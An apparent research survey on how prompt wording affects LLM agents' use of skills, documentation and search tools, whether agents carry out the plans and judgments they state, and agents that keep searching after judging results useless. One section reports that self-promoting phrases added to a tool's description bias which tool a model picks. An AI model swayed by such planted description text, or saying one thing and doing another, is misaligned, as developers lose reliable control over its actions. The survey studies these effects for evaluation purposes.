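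Wix didn't vary the wording of its instructions or report how often agents opened a skill, so its test can't confirm Vercel's figures. But agents that had to fetch documentation pages did well, which weakens the case that information must already be in the prompt. The test also gives some support to Vercel's account of the blunt wording, because agents with a skill followed it closely even when it was wrong. One skill prescribed a software library that didn't match the project's setup, and the agent had to rebuild its work from scratch, using 94 percent more tokens than an agent with the documentation.

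University researchers have run tests with more tasks and have published their methods. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), Liu, Ji and colleagues gave three models 84 tasks, each with skills written for it, and ran every task three times.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, no skills | 35.4% | 21.8% | 20.5% |
| Pass rate, agent chooses whether to open skills | 51.2% | 38.9% | 31.6% |
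| Runs in which it chose to open at least one | 62% | 86% | 74% |
| Pass rate, with an instruction to open all of them | 55.4% | 38.5% | 41.2% |

Here skills helped every model even without an instruction to use them, though these skills were unusually helpful and sometimes came close to spelling out the solution. Telling the models to open them added about four points for Claude, almost ten for Qwen and nothing for Kimi. Kimi already opened a skill in most runs, so the instruction had less to add. The effect of such an instruction therefore depends on what the agent does without it, and Vercel's 26 points shouldn't be taken as typical.

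Strong wording can also fail. In *Lost in Implicit Routing*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) used a prompt telling the agent that it "MUST check" for a matching skill before executing commands. With only the relevant skills installed, three open models failed to open any skill in 9.3 percent of runs. When the researchers added 1,000 irrelevant skills, that rose to 51.6 percent. The models could still recognise most of the right skills. They picked out 73.9 percent of them when choosing skills was their only task, but opened 27.4 percent when they also had to do the work.

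On ten of the tasks, the researchers added an instruction to consider skills before starting. It cut the share of runs without any skill from 62.2 to 15.7 percent and raised the share of relevant skills that agents opened from 18.6 to 44.6 percent. When the researchers hid the text about irrelevant skills, so that the agents had less to read, the agents opened 63.9 percent of the relevant ones. Vercel's agents had an easier task because their instruction named one particular skill.

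Opening fewer skills didn't always reduce success by much. In a smaller test of Claude Opus 4.6 by Liu, Chen and Zhang, the share of relevant skills the model opened fell from 81.3 to 30.9 percent when irrelevant skills were added, but its pass rate fell only from 64.9 to 62.2 percent. The model could evidently do many of the tasks without opening the relevant skills.

The same is true of many ordinary programming tasks, where a file like AGENTS.md does little. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) gave Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, up to 17 tasks from three real software projects. The agents had no guide to the project, the full guide in their prompt, or a set of files to open when needed. Their pass rates stayed between 53 and 59 percent in every setup. The near misses Khatri examined came from poor design or faulty code, which nothing in the guide would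 have fixed. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect.

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four combinations of agent and model on 138 tasks from 12 projects. Guides written by the projects' developers raised the success rate by 2.4 points on average, which could easily be chance. The agents followed the guides' instructions and did more exploring and testing, and costs rose by over 20 percent. Vercel's perfect score probably wouldn't carry over to tasks like these, because Vercel chose tasks that depend on facts a model is unlikely to know.

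### The wording of descriptions

Before an agent opens a skill, it can see only the skill's name and description, so their wording should strongly affect whether it opens the skill. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) gave DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash a skill about checking one's work, with a description that mentioned software terms such as "creating PRs" (proposing changes to a project's code). The agent opened the skill in none of 75 customer-service conversations. After an automatic optimiser rewrote the skill, including its description, the agent opened it in 60 of 75. The optimiser also changed the skill's contents, but the agent couldn't see those before deciding whether to open it.

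The agent opened the rewritten skill more often, but this didn't show that the skill was better. In other runs, when the researchers put each skill's full text in the prompt, the rewritten version didn't outperform the original by more than the usual variation between runs. The agent also didn't reliably prefer the skill meant for the task. On a set of office tasks, it opened the skill optimised for customer service in 79 of 120 runs and the one optimised for those tasks in 67.

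An accurate description of a skill can also discourage an agent from opening it. *mimeo* (2026) turned the published work of well-known AI experts into skills and gave agents tasks such as code review. The agents opened a skill in five of 16 runs, and never opened the one based on Richard Sutton, whose research agenda doesn't sound relevant to reviewing code.

The descriptions of ordinary tools similarly affect which tool a model picks. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) offered models two copies of the same tool and added a sentence to one copy's description, calling it "the most effective function for this purpose" and saying that it "should be called whenever possible". GPT-4.1 then used the edited copy correctly in 78.3 percent of cases and the original in 10.5 percent, a ratio of about seven to one. The ratio was nearly eight to one for Qwen2.5-7B,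 and above eleven to one for both models when several edits were combined.

Adding the empty claim that a tool "is actively maintained" to its description made GPT-4.1 use it about four times as often as a copy without the claim. The order of the tools also affected which one it used. When the two descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 used the first tool correctly in 80.2 percent of cases and the second in 13.6 percent, so the researchers ran each comparison in both orders.

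These ratios measure which tool a model chooses, not how often it uses tools. Every question in the test required a tool. GPT-4.1 made a correct call with at least one of the two tools in 81.0 percent of cases when their descriptions were identical, and in 78.9 percent when the most effective sentence was added to one of them. The edit moved calls from one copy to the other without producing more correct calls. The results therefore don't show that praising a single search tool in its description will make a model search more.

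### OpenAI's advice on eagerness

OpenAI's guides recommend wordings for making a model gather more or less information, but they give no figures for how these affect searching. The reminders for GPT-4.1 encouraged it to use tools when unsure. The *GPT-5 prompting guide* also includes wordings for gathering less, because GPT-5 gathers a lot of context by default.

To make GPT-5 search less, the guide suggests lowering its reasoning effort, telling it when it has enough information, or limiting the number of calls. It also recommends letting the model answer "even if it might not be fully correct". Under the cost rule described earlier, that wording lowers the value of a right answer, so fewer searches are worth making.

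To make GPT-5 do more, the guide suggests raising the reasoning effort and instructing the model to keep working until the task is done. When uncertain, the model should "research or deduce the most reasonable approach and continue". This wording lets the model guess instead of searching, so it may reduce questions to the user without increasing lookups. Davidson and colleagues' results on invented terms give some empirical support to the advice on reasoning effort.

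The guide's best example comes from Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with an AI agent. Cursor's prompt included the instruction "Be THOROUGH when gathering information". This had worked well with older models, which searched too little without it, but on small tasks it led GPT-5 to search repeatedly when its internal knowledge was enough. After Cursor softened the wording, the model made better decisions about when to search. An instruction that gets one model to search enough can therefore make its successor search too much. Cursor gives no numbers, but its experience fits the results for Kimi and Qwen, where the same instruction had no effect on one model and a large effect on the other.

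OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, the guide for its current models, has no prompt for making them search more or less. Its advice is mostly about models that stop too early. It says a model that is about to end its turn with a plan or a suggested next step should carry out that step instead, which is close to the old advice for GPT-4.1. OpenAI says its suggested prompts address behaviour it has seen in these models, so poorly judged searching may have become less of a problem, but the absence of a prompt is weak evidence for that.

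### More lookups or better ones

Amani and colleagues found that o4-mini searched the web less when they gave it a newer model's instructions, but they didn't establish whether the searches it dropped were unnecessary.

In Kale's results for GPT-5-mini, an instruction to search every time would have added about 176 searches on the memory set and corrected at most ten answers. On the questions about the present, it would have added only 36 searches, each on a question that the model got wrong. Telling a model to search whenever the answer may have changed would therefore probably do more good, with fewer searches, than telling it to always search.

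Vercel's test couldn't reveal unnecessary lookups, because it included no tasks for which the documentation was irrelevant. Liu, Ji and colleagues came closer to testing for them. In one setup, they removed the skills written for the tasks and left the agents to search a collection of 34,000 others. Claude opened a skill in only 16 percent of these runs, Kimi in 38 percent and Qwen in 55 percent. Kimi and Qwen then did slightly worse than with no skills at all, while Claude did slightly better. Claude had already opened skills least often when good ones were available, but its rate also fell the most when they weren't. Each model used a different harness and found its own skills, so the models themselves may not explain all of the difference.

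In *Skill Roulette*, Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026) plan to test how the wording of an instruction affects whether agents open skills. They will give Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol no instruction, "Use skills where relevant", "You must use available skills", or an order that names the skill to use. They will run each version both with a relevant skill available and with only irrelevant ones, which should show whether stronger wording also makes agents open skills they don't need. With ten runs per condition, two opening rates must differ by at least 40 percentage points to count as significantly different, so the experiment will detect only large effects.

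## Whether declaring a plan or a judgment first makes an agent follow it

A developer can have an agent write a plan for the task, or a judgment about whether it needs a tool, before it acts. That text stays in the prompt, so it could influence what the model does next. How much it does so varies between experiments. In one, models that had just called a question unknowable almost never answered it. In another, models with their own plan in the prompt skipped or reordered steps in most tasks.

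### Plans that models wrote and did not keep

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three open models write a plan and then carry out the task, without restricting how they did it. The tasks came from four benchmarks: ALFWorld (household chores in a simulated house explored through text), Mind2Web and WebArena (using websites), and SWE-bench Verified (repairing software).

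The model first chose one of four types of plan. A predefined plan is a fixed list of steps. A sequential plan may change after each step, and a hierarchical plan divides the task into subgoals. The fourth type, called "search", means listing several alternative plans and picking the best, not looking things up.

A program then checked whether the model had followed its plan. It discarded any text that didn't describe an action and matched each remaining step to the model's actions using rules written for each benchmark. A plan counted as followed only if the program could match every step in the planned order. Extra actions between steps were allowed, so a model that planned to take a mug from the countertop could try two countertops before finding the mug.

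| Share of plans kept | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22 to 45 percent for three of the benchmarks, but Gemma's rate on SWE-bench Verified is well below that. Rates are much higher on WebArena, which the range doesn't cover.

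Oota and colleagues report that agents deviate more from their plans as the plans get longer. On Mind2Web, Qwen3.6 followed 62.4 percent of its shortest plans, 31.5 percent of those with four or five steps, 17.9 percent of those with six or seven, 8.6 percent of those with eight to ten, and 4.2 percent of those with more than ten.

A plan fails the check if the model misses even one step, so the pass rate would decline like this for longer plans even if the model were equally likely to carry out every step. If Qwen3.6 had a 77 percent chance of carrying out each step, it would follow in full 27 to 35 percent of plans with four or five steps, 16 to 21 percent of those with six or seven, and 7 to 12 percent of those with eight to ten. The measured rates fall within these ranges.

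On ALFWorld, the decline was steeper than a constant failure rate per step would explain. Gemma followed 49.6 percent of plans with four or five steps and 4.8 percent of those with six or seven. Its longer plans were mostly hierarchical, and it followed fewer than 1 percent of the hierarchical ones, so the type of plan may matter as well as the length.

The check is also a rough measure, because people often disagree about whether an agent followed its plan. Two people who judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs agreed on only 71, a kappa of 0.35 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The program agreed with each of them about as well, with kappas of 0.31 and 0.34, so it is roughly as good as a person at this judgment.

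### Departures that made sense

An agent is sometimes right to depart from its plan. In one ALFWorld task, the model had to heat a tomato and throw it away. Its plan had one route if the tomato was in the fridge and another if it was on the countertop. The model opened the fridge, then took the tomato from the countertop. The check requires every step of both routes, even though carrying them all out would have been pointless. Oota and colleagues warn that results for this type of plan aren't directly comparable with the others.

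Sequential plans raise a similar problem. By definition, the model may revise them as it goes, so changing one doesn't count as failing to follow it. DeepSeek chose sequential plans for at least 107 of the 134 ALFWorld tasks.

Predefined plans are a better test because the model has chosen a type that rules out changes. DeepSeek and Qwen3.6 kept 26 to 30 percent of their predefined plans on Mind2Web and SWE-bench Verified, but more than half of their sequential plans on Mind2Web. The comparison is rough because the models chose the two types for different tasks, but declaring a plan fixed doesn't seem to have made them stick to it.

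### When software enforces the plan

Putting a model's own plan in its prompt did little to improve its success rate. DeepSeek completed 44.0 percent of ALFWorld tasks without a plan and 48.0 percent with one. On Mind2Web, its success rate fell from 5.8 percent without a plan to 3.8 percent with one.

Oota and colleagues then wrote a separate program for each type of plan, which controlled the order of the work. In the best result, DeepSeek's success rate on ALFWorld rose from 48.0 to 91.8 percent when the software used the "search" program on every task, whatever type of plan the model had declared. When the software used the program for the declared type, the success rate was 72.1 percent.

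The "search" type also had more attempts, because it tried about three plans per task, each from a fresh start, and a judge chose the best run. To test whether the extra attempts explained the gain, the researchers gave the ordinary agent three runs without a plan and used the same judge. DeepSeek's success rate was then 52.6 percent, so extra attempts explain little of its gain. They explain about half of the gain for Qwen3.6, which completed 54.0 percent of tasks with an unenforced plan, 66.4 percent with three ordinary runs and a judge, and 79.6 percent with the "search" type.

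Most of the benefit of enforcing a plan seems to come from how the software divides up the work, rather than from keeping the agent to the plan. Enforcing predefined plans, where the software never changes the list of steps, raised DeepSeek's success on ALFWorld by about eight points and Qwen3.6's by one. Enforcing hierarchical plans, where the software hands subgoals to separate workers, raised DeepSeek's success by 36 points and Qwen3.6's by 17. The hierarchical runs also used more model calls.

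Enforcing the order doesn't guarantee that the agent finishes the plan, either. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek completed every step of an enforced predefined plan in only 1 percent of tasks before its budget ran out.

The models' choices of plan type also contained little useful information. When the researchers randomly shuffled each model's choices among the tasks, its expected success stayed about the same in all ten combinations of model and benchmark. Making a model follow its choice has limited value if that choice is no better than a shuffled one.

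None of these experiments tested web search on its own. The software also required a tool call in the agent's first turns, so a model couldn't begin by announcing an action and then stopping, as GPT-4.1 did. The results show whether agents stay with a plan once they are working, but provide little evidence about whether a stated intention leads to a first call.

### Calling a question unknowable before answering it

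Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, tested a much simpler commitment. Twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, were asked whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days, and could answer with a probability, search the web, or decline. The right choice was to decline, because the direction of a share price over such a short period is close to a coin flip and no search can return a future price.

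The models answered 6.5 percent of the time when given only the question, and 54.0 percent of the time when the prompt also contained a panel of market indicators, such as moving averages. With the panel, the probabilities they gave were slightly worse than saying 50 percent every time. In a related experiment, a panel of invented numbers had almost the same effect as a real one.

Aggarwal then told the models to classify each question as knowable or not before acting. This instruction reduced the share of answers from 54.0 to 10.2 percent. An instruction of the same length that only asked the models to be thorough and diligent reduced it to 47.6 percent, so the longer prompt doesn't explain the larger drop.

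The models classified 90 percent of the questions with a panel as unknowable. Across runs with and without a panel, they applied that label 910 times and then answered anyway four times (0.4 percent). In the runs with a panel, where the pressure to answer was greater, the rate was 0.9 percent.

The published percentages imply that the models answered in about 49 of roughly 480 decisions with the panel (10.2 percent). About four of those answers came after the model had called the question unknowable. The other 45 came from the roughly 48 questions it had not called unknowable. The classification therefore matched the decision in nearly every case, whether or not the model had called the question unknowable.

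This is the strongest evidence that a stated judgment can determine an action, but the test made consistency easy. The option to decline described the question as "genuinely unpredictable", so the choice was obvious for a model that had just written much the same thing. A web search also counted as not answering, so the 0.4 percent does not show whether any models called a question unknowable and then searched anyway.

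The paper doesn't include the classification instruction. If that instruction also told the models to decline unknowable questions, the result partly measures whether they follow instructions.

Aggarwal concludes that the models already had the right judgment and failed to use it. They may instead have formed the judgment only when asked. In the usual format, a model wrote its decision first and a one-sentence reason afterwards, so the written reason could not inform the decision. The new instruction put the judgment first. This change of order might explain much of the effect, although models that reason before replying could have considered the matter before writing their decision.

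### Asking a model whether it needs a tool

The experiment closest to a search decision is in an appendix to the study by Cheng and colleagues. They gave four small models the same arithmetic problems and TruthfulQA questions as before, but first asked whether using an external tool was necessary. The model could reply only "yes" or "no". They then told the model to answer the original question, with its reply still in the conversation.

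The table below compares the models' unprompted calls with their replies when asked. It scores both against real need using the Matthews correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. The scores for unprompted calls come from the study's published counts.

| | Unprompted calls against need | Yes/no reply against need | Action contradicted reply | Asking changed the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
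| **TruthfulQA** | | | | |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.23 | undefined | 0% | 27% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.10 | −0.04 | 10% | 27% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.06 | 0.19 | 36% | 35% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 0.05 | 13% | 21% |
| **Arithmetic** | | | | |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.15 | 0.07 | 5% | 18% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.07 | 0.23 | 20% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.16 | 0.23 | 4% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.22 | 0.20 | 2% | 49% |

The models mostly did what they had said. In six of the eight cases, they contradicted their reply no more than 13 percent of the time, either by not searching after saying they needed to or by searching after saying they didn't. The clear exception was Qwen3-4B on TruthfulQA, which contradicted its reply on more than a third of the questions. Cheng and colleagues suggest that once the reply is part of the conversation, the model tends to stay consistent with it, but they did not test this explanation separately.

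The models were poor at saying when they needed to search. On TruthfulQA, three of the four were worse at this than they had been at deciding when to search without being asked. On arithmetic, their replies were also much less informative than the best probes of their activations.

When asked first whether it needed to search, Llama-3.1-8B answered "no" to every TruthfulQA question and then never searched. Its actions matched its answers every time, but it no longer made the 98 necessary searches it had made without being asked.

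Its mismatch rate would still have improved slightly, because it also stopped making unnecessary searches. A developer who looked only at that rate, or only at whether the model did what it said, would think the question had helped.

Asking models about tools changed their decision about whether to call one in 18 to 49 percent of cases. Cheng and colleagues therefore warn that studies that ask such questions may not describe how the same models behave in ordinary use.

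### Right reasoning and greedy choices

An agent doesn't always act on a judgment it has just written. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested Google's Gemma 2 models, which have 2 to 27 billion parameters, on bandit problems. In one version, the model has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can from a set of coloured buttons, each with an unknown average reward. It has to try the buttons often enough to find a good one. A greedy player presses whichever button has given the best rewards so far and may never discover a better one.

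Before each press, the model wrote brief reasoning and then named a button in the same output. The reasoning was correct 87 percent of the time, but the model made the greedy choice in 64 percent of those cases. That figure may overstate how often the model contradicted its reasoning, because a good strategy also returns to the best button at times.

Writing out their reasoning still changed what the models did. With ten buttons, the two larger models tried an average of 6.5 when they reasoned first and about 2.5 when they named a button without reasoning. Further training that rewarded the models for the results of their choices narrowed the gap between reasoning and action.

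Gemma 2 dates from 2024, so newer models may do better. However, the larger Llama-3.3-70B failed in a similar way when Sun and colleagues had it reason before acting.

### Why the results might differ

The experiments differ in what the model declared, how soon it had to act, and whether anything held it to its words:

| What the model declared | When it acted | Enforcement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
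| A plan, averaging five to eight steps | Over up to 24 actions | None in the free runs | Kept 12 to 68% of plans |
| Whether a question was knowable | Apparently in the same reply | None, unless the instruction told it to decline | Answered 0.4% of questions it called unknowable |
| Whether it needed a tool | In the next reply | None | Contradicted itself in 0 to 36% of cases |
| Reasoning about which button to press | In the same reply | None | Chose greedily after 64% of correct reasoning |

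The findings may disagree partly because the researchers counted differently. A model that carries out each step of a plan 77 percent of the time looks unreliable if one missed step counts as failing the whole plan. On a single yes-or-no decision, the same rate would fall within the range that Cheng and colleagues found. This is only a hypothesis, because the measures are so different.

Delay is another possible explanation. A plan has to last through many actions, and each action brings new information that may give the model a reason to change course. The models that classified a question or said whether they needed a tool learned nothing new before they acted. But delay can't be the whole explanation, because the Gemma models chose a button immediately after their reasoning and still often chose greedily.

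A third hypothesis is that a statement guides a model's action better when the model doesn't have to work out which action follows from it. "This is unknowable" directly implies declining, and "no, I don't need a tool" directly implies answering. After reasoning correctly about a bandit problem, the model may still have to decide which button to press, and habits from training could then determine its choice. This would also explain why a plan step such as "find the second pillow" can lead to many different actions.

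None of the four studies tested these explanations against one another. That would require keeping the declaration the same while varying the delay, the new information that arrives, or how directly the wording names the action.

Whether it helps a model to follow its judgment also depends on what it has to judge. Aggarwal's models only had to recognise that nobody can know a future share price, and acting on that judgment was right. But a model that wrongly says it does not need to look up the opening year of the Harrow Lane baths will probably skip the search and give the user the wrong year.

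## Agents that keep searching after judging the results useless

After each search result, an agent must decide whether to search again or answer. Suppose an agent looks up the opening year of the Harrow Lane baths and gets a page about garden ponds. A second query is sensible because different words might find the right page, but after six pages about ponds, a seventh query is probably a waste.

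*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents stop calling a tool once they have judged several of its results in a row useless. Most agents kept calling it. GPT-4.1, by contrast, announced calls that it did not make.

### A search tool that fails on schedule

The questions came from HotpotQA, a public collection from 2018. Each one needs two facts from different Wikipedia articles, such as who directed a film and where that person was born. For each question, the agent could search ten paragraphs, two of which held the facts it needed. It could also look up a word in the current article, or finish by giving an answer. It could take up to eight actions per question, including the final answer. The basic prompt left out both this limit and the rule that an unanswered question counted as wrong.

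The software made a search fail by replacing its result with a paragraph from another question's collection. The researchers ran every question on six schedules. The tool always worked on one and always failed on another. On three more, it returned one, two or three bad results before recovering, and on the last it worked twice and then failed permanently. Neither giving up after one bad result nor searching indefinitely would work well on every schedule.

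After each result, the software copied the conversation and asked the model, in the copy, whether it had been useful. The model had to answer in one word, which was never added to the real conversation. The question therefore could not affect what the agent did next, unlike the questions about tools in the test by Cheng and colleagues.

The study covered four general open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5, and Search-R1, an open model trained to search. The four general open models ran with reasoning mode off in the main tests. Most models answered 300 questions.

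### Accurate judgments, few stops

The models' judgments usually separated useless results from useful ones. Wherever the study recorded judgments, the models rated 97 to 100 percent of the failing tool's results useless. When a paragraph with a needed fact first appeared, most models rated it useful 77 to 98 percent of the time, though Qwen2.5-7B did so only 57 percent of the time.

The next table covers the 300 questions on which the tool always failed. It shows in how many runs the agent judged the results useless five times in a row, and in how many of those runs it then gave an answer.

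| | Runs with five useless judgments in a row | Runs in which the agent then answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 122 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 282 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 292 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 284 | 19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 284 | 1 |

Qwen2.5-7B has fewer such runs because it often answered after a single useless result. The others mostly searched until they ran out of actions.

Claude Haiku 4.5 would have answered many more questions correctly if it had stopped searching sooner. When the harness made it answer from memory after it had judged its search results useless for the fifth time, it was right on 114 of 284 questions, or 40 percent. Without this intervention, it got none of the 300 questions right. The judgments and the unaided searches come from separate runs on the same questions, but this hardly weakens the result, because the unaided agent ran out of actions on 282 of the 284.

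The smaller models could answer fewer questions correctly. In a later analysis, the three with 7 or 8 billion parameters would have been right 15 to 17 percent of the time if they had answered after judging the search results useless, and at most 7 percent if they kept searching.

An agent might reasonably keep searching if it expected the next search to work. To test this, Zhang and colleagues used a separate copy of the conversation to ask the three smallest models how likely they were to succeed if they continued and if they answered immediately. Qwen3-8B overrated continuing, which may explain part of its behaviour. But Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favoured answering, and Qwen2.5-7B at only 267 of 2,443.

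The models also judged the search results in their ordinary reasoning, and those judgments agreed with their one-word replies 87 to 96 percent of the time. This is evidence that they did not form judgments only because someone asked for them. After judging five results in a row useless in their written reasoning, Qwen3-8B answered on 1 of 287 questions and Qwen3-32B on 16 of 252.

### Comparing agents at the same step

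One useless result is weak evidence that a search tool is broken, because a working tool also returns pages that don't help. In a simulation, Zhang and colleagues assumed that a model would call 45 percent of a working tool's results useless and 99 percent of a broken tool's. Each useless result then multiplies the odds that the tool is broken by 0.99 / 0.45, or 2.2. If one tool in ten is broken, and each result is independent of the others, the chance that the agent's tool is broken rises from 10 percent to 20 percent after one useless result, 54 percent after three and 85 percent after five. A good agent would therefore become more likely to stop as the run of useless results grows.

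Comparing an agent's answer rate after four or five failed results with its rate after one or two can make the agent look responsive to evidence when it simply answers after a fixed number of steps. This is because, when a tool fails from the start, the number of failures rises with the number of steps. A simulated agent that always answered at its sixth action, whatever the results, scored +0.50 on this measure.

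The study's main measure, the time-matched contrast, removes this problem by comparing agents at the same step. Take two agents that have each seen five results:

- The first has judged all five useless.
- The second judged the first result useless, the second useful and the last three useless.

Both have used the same number of actions, and both have just seen a useless result. They differ in how much unbroken bad evidence they have. The contrast is the share of agents in the first position that answer, minus the share in the second position that do. The researchers calculated it separately after three, four, five and six results and took a weighted average:

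Δ = Σ *w*(*t*) × [*p*(*t*, unbroken) − *p*(*t*, mixed)] / Σ *w*(*t*)

Here *t* is the number of results so far, *p* is the share of agents that answer, and *w*(*t*) gives more weight to steps with many histories of both kinds. The score averages zero for an agent that stops at a fixed step or only when it runs out of actions, and is above zero for one that stops because useless results have accumulated.

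With the basic prompt, all four general open models scored between −0.02 and −0.11, meaning they were slightly less likely to answer after an unbroken run of useless results than after a mixed history. A negative score can be reasonable, because an agent that has found something useful may have good reason to answer. A separate statistical model therefore estimated the effect of each additional useless result while allowing for earlier useful ones. For the three smallest models, each extra useless judgment lowered the chance of answering by 1 or 2 percentage points, so these agents did not become readier to stop as useless results accumulated, whether or not their earlier searches had helped.

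An agent that would stop after seven useless results would also score zero on this measure, because it runs out of actions before that threshold makes any difference. A low score therefore shows only that useless results don't make the agent stop within eight actions. They might if it were allowed more.

### What the prompts changed

The basic prompt told the model that it answers questions "by interacting with a Wikipedia-like knowledge base". A model could fairly read that as a reason not to answer from memory, and nothing in the prompt made searching costly. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried several additions:

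- **Permission.** The agent may answer from its own knowledge if the results don't help.
- **Budget.** The agent also learns that it has eight actions, sees how many are left, and learns that no answer counts as wrong.
- **Stated rule.** With permission to use its memory, the agent reads that it should stop and answer after five useless results in a row.
- **Price.** On top of the budget, each call costs 0.05 points and a right answer earns 1.
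- **Running count.** After each result, the agent sees its own judgment and how many useless ones it has made in a row, and must weigh continuing against answering.

In the last row of the table below, the harness enforced the rule instead. Each cell gives the time-matched contrast, followed by the share of correct answers averaged over the six schedules.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
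|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | −0.11; 19% | −0.02; 26% | −0.06; 45% | −0.07; 51% |
| Permission | −0.16; 21% | −0.19; 27% | −0.32; 42% | +0.01; 52% |
| Budget | −0.18; 33% | −0.10; 31% | −0.20; 46% | 0.00; 58% |
| Stated rule | −0.31; 21% | +0.09; 27% | −0.18; 44% | +0.08; 53% |
| Price | −0.18; 33% | −0.17; 32% | −0.19; 46% | +0.09; 58% |
| Running count | −0.24; 36% | −0.14; 27% | −0.15; 43% | not run |
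| Enforced rule | +0.33; 24% | +0.37; 33% | +0.33; 47% | +0.33; 57% |

Permission raised Qwen3-8B's success with the permanently broken tool from 1 to 20 percent. Much of its endless searching under the basic prompt therefore came from how it interpreted its instructions. But with permission, it gave up too readily when the tool would have recovered after three failures. It answered 55 percent of those questions before seeing a real result, and its overall success fell.

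Stating the budget raised success for every model, and for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B it worked better than the enforced rule. These higher success rates don't show that the agents learned when to stop. The contrast stayed at or below zero, and with the broken tool the three smallest models gave between 51 and 79 percent of their answers on the last action.

Doubling the budget to sixteen actions moved these three models' median answer with the broken tool from the eighth action to the sixteenth. Qwen3-8B went from 5.8 calls per question to 12.0, and its success rate with that tool went from 20 to 18 percent. It had been stopping at the deadline, so a later deadline only led to more useless searches. A deadline still works well when calls are cheap and the limit is low, but searching until the deadline could be expensive in a product that allows an agent hundreds of steps.

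Writing the rule into the prompt wasn't enough, which suggests the agents lacked more than a policy. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B followed it a little, with contrasts about a quarter the size of those the enforced rule produced. The other two answered early regardless of how they had judged the results. Showing the running count didn't help either, so the agents weren't just losing track. Qwen2.5-7B had its best prompt-only success rate with the running count, but it achieved this by answering early in general.

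Claude Haiku 4.5 reacted differently to two of these prompts. It succeeded on 52 percent of 200 questions with the basic prompt, 56 percent with the stated rule, 61 percent with the enforced rule and 66 percent with the price. With the price, it answered almost every question where the tool was broken, but its stopping did not depend on how long the tool had been failing. The five-point lead over the enforced rule may be partly due to fixes in the newer runs for formatting problems that had spoiled 4 or 5 percent of the earlier ones. Even so, a developer who mainly wants right answers from this model might do as well by stating a price as by enforcing a rule.

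Agents might also keep using a bad tool because the only alternative is to give up. In a further test, the prompt offered a second search tool that was slower and more expensive but always worked. When the first tool was broken, Qwen3-32B had switched to the second by the fourth action on 95 percent of questions. Llama-3.1-8B had switched on 17 percent. It answered 5 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 50 percent when the first tool worked.

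### A rule in the harness

Under the enforced rule, the harness counted the agent's one-word judgments and, after five in a row were "useless", removed every action except finishing. As with the enforced plans described earlier, the software enforced a step that the model's own words had not led it to take.

Success rose for all four general open models and for Claude Haiku 4.5, by 3 to 10 percentage points over the six schedules. The positive contrast in the table is expected, because the rule stops agents on the same evidence that the contrast measures. The stopping point did not change when the budget doubled, which is more informative. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B still answered at the sixth action with the broken tool.

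To measure how much of the gain comes from the model's judgment, a control experiment applied the same rule to random judgments that came out "useless" at the model's usual rate. The real judgments did only 1 to 3 points better. For Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the random judgments produced more than half of the rule's gain, so a good part of the benefit came from making the agent answer at all. A crude check of whether a result shared enough words with the question did about as well as the model's judgments. Unrelated paragraphs are easy to spot, so the model's judgment may help more when useless results are harder to recognize.

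The rule can also stop the agent too soon. The researchers chose the threshold of five using practice questions where the tool recovered after at most three failures. When they made the tool recover after five failures, the rule cut Qwen3-8B's success rate from 41 to 20 percent and Qwen3-32B's from 43 to 29 percent. A developer would have to set the threshold from records of how the real tool fails.

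Asking for a judgment after every result adds a short model call. The harness can avoid most of this extra computation by scanning the agent's written reasoning for phrases that dismiss the result. For three of the four general open models, scanning gave success within about one point of the original rule. It failed for Qwen2.5-7B, which seldom writes down a judgment.

### Claude Sonnet 5 and reasoning

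Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model whose decisions about when to stop searching, made without help, depended partly on the evidence. With the broken tool, it answered 69 of 100 questions and got 40 of them right.

The software didn't save most of the one-word judgments, so Zhang and colleagues instead compared a tool that had failed from the start with one that had failed only from the third result, at the same step. Claude Sonnet 5 was 12 percentage points more likely to answer when the tool had failed from the start (95 percent interval, 5 to 18), while Claude Haiku 4.5 was 2 points less likely. Sonnet acted alone, but its difference was within the range of 8 to 19 points found for the open models with the rule enforced.

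The unaided model still searched for too long, using up all its actions on 29 (45 percent) of the 65 questions where the enforced rule took effect. Enforcing the rule raised its success rate with the broken tool from 40 to 51 percent. Across all six schedules, the gain was 2 percentage points, which could be due to chance with only 100 questions.

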